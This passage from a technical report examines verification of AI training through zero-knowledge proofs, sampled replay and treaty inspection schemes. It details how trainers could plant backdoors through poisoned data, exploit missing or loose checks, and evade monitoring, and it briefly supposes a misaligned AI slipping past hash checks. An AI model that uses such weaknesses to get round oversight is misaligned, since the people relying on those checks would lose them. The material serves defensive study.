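Proving every update doesn't stop that employee either, if the backdoor examples go into the dataset before the trainer commits to it. Each example then has a valid path to the root, and the training on it is done correctly. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit does not protect against poisoned data.

Zero knowledge makes such examples harder to find, because the auditor cannot browse the data. A client who supplies the dataset can compute the Merkle root itself, so any added example fails the membership check. A regulator auditing a company's private data can't do this.

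ZKAudit lets outsiders ask questions about the hidden data instead. After training, the trainer computes an agreed function of the dataset and proves that the answer is correct. In one test, the function compared the features of 1,020 flower pictures with those of a copyright holder's work, at an estimated cost of $108. The auditor must be able to describe what to look for, so an auditor who does not know a backdoor's trigger cannot write a function that searches for it.

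Akgül and colleagues use quotas, such as a limit of 5 percent on medical examples. The trainer proves that it stayed within the limit, but the proof relies on the labels in the committed dataset. A trainer that labels medical records as general text can therefore exceed the limit and still produce a valid proof. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues likewise say that an auditor needs other evidence that the original data is genuine and that the trainer prepared it correctly.

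### Choosing among seeds and branches

A full proof, like a full replay, does not reveal whether the trainer ran the job with many random seeds and kept the best result. The discarded runs need no proofs, so they add little to the total. With VeriLoRA's factor of 137, a trainer could complete 137 ordinary runs with roughly the computing that one proof takes. The chance that at least one of them falls among the best 1 percent of possible outcomes is

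$$1 - 0.99^{137} \approx 0.75$$

"Best" here could mean the highest benchmark score, or the strongest bias towards a product that the trainer wants to promote.

ZKAudit limits this choice for the order of the data. The trainer commits to every example, sorts the commitments, and only then receives a public random value that determines the order. This also prevents the trainer from designing an order that plants hidden behaviour in the model. The adapter's starting weights and any other random choices should depend on the same value.

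Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also describe a version without public randomness, in which the Merkle root of the data determines the order. The trainer cannot design the order, but it can try many orders by changing a salt, as it could if the draw were computed from its own seal.

Even with public randomness, the client should accept only one set of commitments for each job, as with the seal in a sampled audit. It should also fix the number of training steps in advance, because a trainer who can stop at any time can keep whichever checkpoint looks best.

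Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, avoid the problem for simpler models by proving that the finished model is close to the best possible one for the committed data. This requires a loss with a single lowest point. If the loss curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least $\mu$, the gradient limits how far the weights $W$ can be from the optimum $W^*$:

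$$\|W - W^*\| \le \frac{\|\nabla L(W)\|}{\mu}$$

For the loss $(W - 3)^2$, $\mu$ is 2. If a trainer submits $W = 3.01$, the gradient there is 0.02, so the optimum is within $0.02/2 = 0.01$ of the submitted value. This bound requires only one gradient over the whole dataset, regardless of the number of training steps. The seed hardly matters, because every successful run ends near the same point. This reasoning does not extend to neural networks, and it gives no protection against poisoned data.

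### Mistakes in the equations

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that the guarantees of verifiable computing apply to a "correctly constructed" program. If the equations contain a mistake, even a sound proof system will certify the wrong computation. The published descriptions of two of the systems above contain such mistakes, though their software may differ.

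The first concerns division, which ZKAudit uses constantly to return numbers to their usual scale. To prove that $a/c$ rounds to $b$, the trainer supplies a remainder $r$ with

$$2a + c = 2cb + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 2c$$

For 7/3, the correct values are $b = 2$ and $r = 5$, since 17 = 6 × 2 + 5. The limits on $r$ ensure that no other $b$ works. However, the paper's list of checks requires only that $2c - r$ lie between zero and a large maximum, so $r$ can be negative. Then $b = 100$ and $r = -583$ also pass, because 6 × 100 − 583 = 17. A trainer could claim that 7/3 rounds to 100, and could distort almost any result in the same way. Also checking that $r$ is not negative would prevent this.

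The second mistake is in VeriLoRA's gradient formula. Each block of a transformer, the type of network used in current language models, adds its input to its output. In simplified form, a block turns $u$ into $u + f(u)$, whose slope is $1 + f'(u)$. The printed formula includes only a version of the second term. If $f'(u)$ is 0.1, the correct slope is 1.1, but the formula gives 0.1. If the software matched the formula, it would reject a trainer who ran standard LoRA and accept one who used the wrong gradients. The experiments measured proving time, not the quality of the trained models, so they would not have revealed the mistake.

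Tests that use honest training runs can expose the second kind of mistake, because correct training would fail the check, but they can't expose a missing check like the one in the division, because honest values pass all the remaining checks. To find a missing check, someone has to try to prove false claims, as Akgül and colleagues did with their altered settings.

### Approximations that give the trainer a choice

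Whole-number arithmetic makes the model slightly different from one trained in the usual way. On three image datasets, ZKAudit's approximations lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Using numbers eight times coarser would have cut the proving time from 328 to 48 seconds but lowered accuracy further. These approximations do not help a trainer cheat, because if the checks are correct, each calculation has only one acceptable result.

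Akgül and colleagues accept an update if each weight differs from its exact value by no more than the combined error of the softmax approximation and the rounding. The softmax part of this tolerance alone is 0.003 by default. A single AdamW step usually moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, which for LoRA is often around 0.0001. Taken literally, the rule would therefore accept an update 30 times the size of the honest one, in any direction. It would also accept no update at all, much as Proof-of-Learning accepted infinitesimal steps.

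Akgül and colleagues report that their attempts to exploit the tolerances failed, but they describe only attacks on the limits of the softmax approximation. They do not mention a trainer who skips updates or makes a small, deliberate change at every step. A tolerance proportional to the learning rate would at least catch skipped updates.

In *zkLLMPoT*, the proof applies to a copy of the model whose weights the trainer has rounded to whole numbers at a fixed scale. A client who uses the original model therefore needs separate evidence that it behaves like the copy.

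## States that check each other's training under an agreement

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit AI training. Each then has to convince the other that its companies are keeping to the limits, so each country is the trainer in its own data centres and the auditor in its rival's. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes as a worst case that the inspected state works with all its domestic companies to hide violations, while the inspecting state and its companies try to use the inspections to steal weights, code and training data. It also assumes that both states have some of the most capable hackers in the world.

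States that check each other's training worry mainly that the other side will train more than the agreement allows, whereas a client who pays for three epochs worries that the provider will train too little. Even a perfect log of a permitted run does not show what else the same chips did that week, so the auditor needs evidence about everything the chips did.

### Nobody whom both sides can trust

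NVIDIA has to obey the laws of one of the two rivals. The other would have to assume that the company had handed over its attestation keys or altered its chips on its government's orders. Inspecting the chips could not rule out tampering. Cankaya points to researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. The change adds no circuitry and would be hard to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a treaty can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

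A cloud provider can't act as a neutral party, because in this threat model it belongs to the inspected state's coalition. No court could make either government forfeit a deposit, so the penalty has to come from the other government.

### Snapshots from inspected chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early proposal for how states could check each other's training under an agreement. It has three parts.

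- Firmware on each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
- The chip's owner keeps a training transcript, meaning the data, settings and checkpoints that account for the snapshots. Inspectors replay samples of it on a cluster that both sides trust.
- Governments track chips from the factory and keep a directory of their owners, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.

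The snapshots help inspectors detect undeclared runs. If an inspector finds weights that fit no declared run, the owner has to explain them. The arithmetic is the same as in sampled audits, so inspectors need to visit only a small share of the chips. If a forbidden run left snapshots on 1 percent of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 chips would include at least one with a snapshot about 95 percent of the time.

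Shavit's scheme relies on honest firmware in chips that the inspected state physically holds, and on a jointly trusted cluster. One of the schemes in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, also includes a mutually verified data centre. The report concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Cankaya tries to avoid relying on any computer that both sides trust.

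### Recording everything and opening a sample

Cankaya's design treats a group of AI servers as a sealed unit that communicates with the outside only through monitored optical fibres. It records the traffic and examines a sample later.

1. A splitter copies the light in each fibre to a *network tap*, a simple device that hashes the traffic without interpreting it.
2. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspecting state. The inspected state receives the same hashes, recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, and so confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
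3. The inspected state stores the traffic, or keeps the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest of what each stretch contains.
4. Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random. The inspected state has to supply the matching traffic to an evaluation room on its own site.
5. At least three separate clusters in that room check the data against the hashes, rerun the declared computation and test whether it followed the rules. The room releases a verdict only if all of them agree.

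The tap doesn't send timestamps, because a malicious tap could hide stolen data in their last digits. Instead, each side records when the hashes arrive.

| Component | Trusted by | Why the arrangement can work |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre splitters and one-way links | Both sides | They contain no digital logic, and either side can take one to a laboratory |
| Network taps | Inspecting state | The inspected state recomputes every hash |
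| Gateway for outgoing messages | Inspected state | It removes hidden signals, and the inspecting state gets back a copy to compare with the original |
| Evaluation clusters | One by each side, one by a third party | A single dishonest cluster can block a verdict but cannot forge one |
| Fast chips for replay | Neither side | They receive the inputs but not the claimed result |
| Manifest | Neither side relies on it | The clusters check it against the traffic |

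Each side can replay the calculations on fast commercial chips that it doesn't trust. A small device of its own sends the inputs to the chip and compares the chip's answer with the claimed result. The device withholds the claimed result from the chip, because a compromised chip could otherwise repeat it without doing the calculation.

A state could also try to get data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such leaks below kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, leaking the 14-gigabyte weights of a seven-billion-parameter model would take about three and a half years. The evaluation room needs much stricter protection, because the inspecting state's devices handle secrets there and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room may be as small as three server racks, which makes strict protection more practical.

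The design is further along for running models than for training them. A few hundred chips can answer users' requests as a sealed unit, with only text and files crossing the boundary. A large training run exchanges gradients among many thousands of chips, so the sealed unit may have to be the whole cluster. Otherwise the taps must sample very fast internal links, and nobody has shown that this works under realistic conditions. In a comment, Cankaya suggested starting with deployed models and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. Such audits would probably miss a hidden backdoor, and they can't examine a model that the inspected state doesn't disclose.

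### Why a state might behave like a covert adversary

All this equipment would have flaws, and a government with enough time would find some. Cankaya argues that the design can tolerate them because a state that cheats on an agreement wants to stay hidden. Unlike an open attacker, which can fail many times and try again, a covert one is exposed by a single failure. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of exposure and the attempts are independent, the chance of making 22 attempts without being exposed is $0.9^{22}$, or about 10 percent.

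The idea comes from Aumann and Lindell (2007), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, who proposed it for business, financial, political and diplomatic settings where the parties can't be relied on to behave honestly but can't afford to be caught. They measure a protocol by its *deterrence factor* $\varepsilon$, and require roughly

$$\Pr[\text{honest parties detect the cheat}] \ge \varepsilon \times \Pr[\text{cheating takes effect}]$$

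The right side includes the probability of cheating because a party that cheats in only 1 percent of runs can't be caught in half of all runs. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the protocol has to catch it in at least 0.5 percent of runs. In one of Aumann and Lindell's protocols, one party prepares two encrypted circuits and the other opens one at random to check it, which gives $\varepsilon = 1/2$, while using ten circuits raises $\varepsilon$ to 9/10.

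They also require a protocol to be *detection accurate*, meaning that it almost never accuses an honest party. Otherwise, they explain, a party caught cheating could blame a protocol anomaly. Cankaya adopts the deterrence argument but has not shown that the design is detection accurate.

### Rehearsals, faults and false alarms

Cankaya concedes that a state can build a copy of the monitoring equipment and practise on it in secret. This weakens the calculation above, because an attack that worked a thousand times on a copy does not face a fresh 10 percent risk at each use. Cankaya replies that a real attack must beat every layer at once and make the rival's devices produce plausible output, since missing hashes would raise suspicion. A rehearsal also can't reveal which records the inspecting state will pick, and that state can return to old hashes years later with better software. These replies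 make a successful attack harder, but they don't supply the value for $\varepsilon$ that the deterrence argument needs.

When a check does fail, the inspecting state has to work out why. Three kinds of failure call for different responses.

- The inspected state can't produce traffic that matches a hash. Cankaya counts this as a failed challenge. A broken disk is a weak excuse if the agreement requires several copies, much as Aumann and Lindell argue that parties who save their data before each message can't blame a crash.
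- The replay gives a different result. The state may have lied about the computation, but a wrong software version in the manifest or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit would look the same.
- The evaluation clusters disagree. One may be faulty, or one side may have sabotaged its own cluster. A deliberate fault can even leak one bit to the inspecting state, so Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults.

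Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling error from malice the attribution problem, and cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. The draft proposes testing to learn the typical false alarms, and agreeing beforehand on stages of investigation that end in a finding of either error or malice. It doesn't specify those stages.

Commenters on Cankaya's draft raised the problem of false alarms. The system would screen millions of computations a day, partly with "inspector agents", language models that check whether a use was forbidden. If it checked two million a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would raise 20 false alarms daily. One commenter argued that a cheat could stay within the usual range of errors until the inspectors learned to ignore them, without having to evade the sample. A better investigation procedure could not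 fully compensate, because the detector's error rate limits what anyone can conclude from an alarm.

This objection is strong against judgements about how people use a model, but weaker against a check that a model's hash appears on an approved list, because the check has a definite answer. An agreement that relied on deterrence would therefore do better with a few exact rules than with broad bans on harmful use.

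The commenters also disagreed about the burden of exact replay. One argued that a single unpredictable component in the software would prevent it, and that the slowdown from requiring it would push both honest and forbidden work onto unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that much of the software for running models already gives repeatable results. The critic accepted this but maintained that training can't be checked by sampling without a lot of compute, because each step depends on the one before. This last claim is too strong, since ReplayAudit checks samples of training by starting from saved states.

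Another commenter noticed that the threat model contains only human adversaries. A misaligned AI system might act through permitted channels inside an honest country's data centre, and its traffic would pass every hash check. The risk of being caught might not deter it either.

### When the gain outweighs exposure

Deterrence also fails if cheating is worth more than the expected penalty, as it did for the trainer with a $100,000 backdoor. Aumann and Lindell acknowledge that a covert adversary may weigh the benefits of cheating against the risk of being caught. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from one training run might accept near-certain exposure, especially if it expected to finish the run before its rival could respond.

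The size of the penalty is uncertain too. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection and does not specify the response. The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention is not encouraging, because members can demand a challenge inspection but, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, none ever has. The covert model thus fits a state that wants the agreement to last and is tempted to cheat a little, but it is a poor guide to one that has decided to break out.

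### Proving sampled training steps

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the evaluation room, since the inspecting state would no longer need a device that reads the other state's data. Cankaya keeps them as a second plan for when they become practical. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a version for training in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026).

The trainer commits to the architecture, data and starting weights, then publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. Network taps hash the traffic between machines, creating a record that the trainer did not write. The auditor later picks a step, and the trainer reruns it on its own GPUs and proves that randomly chosen values fit both the hashes and the declared procedure. The proof covers the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic instead of a whole-number approximation.

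An earlier estimate put the overhead of proofs for training at about 500,000 times the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 2 to 10 percent, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million training run for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters. Their estimate covers only the extra work during training and leaves out producing the proofs, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

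| Extra work during training | Estimated overhead |
|---|---|
| Deterministic arithmetic | 1.6 to 8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5 to 1.5% |
| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps (81 terabytes) | under 0.1% |

The range for deterministic arithmetic comes from a seven-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Many large runs also split each layer across several GPUs, where existing deterministic settings reduce communication speed by 64 to 89 percent. The team proposes software to avoid this slowdown but has not built it. The hashing figure also depends on optimised code, and a simpler version adds 1.6 to 3.3 percent.

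They expect a working prototype in about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models increasingly drive progress at the frontier, so the first version would miss much of the training that states would most want to limit under an agreement.

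Sampling also makes proofs more practical for running models. Cankaya considers 200,000 GPUs that answer 17 billion requests a day, and 100 more that produce proofs at the speed measured for a 13-billion-parameter model. If no proof failed in a day, this would show with 95 percent confidence that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules, which could still be almost five million requests.

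### Data centres that nobody declared

Every check so far covers only machines that the inspecting state knows about. These checks cannot catch a training run in a secret data centre, however many declared steps the auditor replays, because the site has no taps, provides no hash commitments and never appears in a random sample. A commenter told Cankaya that the design therefore needs at least chip tracking that both sides trust. Cankaya agreed, but treated the problem as out of scope and more political than technical.

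Intelligence agencies can look for data centers, and large ones are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* uses a detection threshold equivalent to 10,000 H100 chips, but notes that this number comes from a single analysis, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but not how small a detectable site could be. It also says that active concealment needs more study. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal computers hidden on the seabed.

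A site with 10,000 H100s is large enough to be dangerous. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips perform about $3.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations a day. They would pass $10^{25}$ operations, the EU's threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, in about a month, and could match the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B in under four months. That model is well behind the frontier of late 2026, but a state could start from weights it already had, or divide the work among several smaller sites.

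*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways to verify limits on research and gives covert projects their own category. Shavit's directory of chip owners is the most direct way to detect hidden chips, because inspectors could ask to see each listed chip and investigate any that its owner couldn't show them. The directory works best for chips that are registered at the factory. Inspectors would have to trace chips sold earlier through sales records and the owners' own declarations, and a state planning to cheat would have a strong incentive to leave some out.
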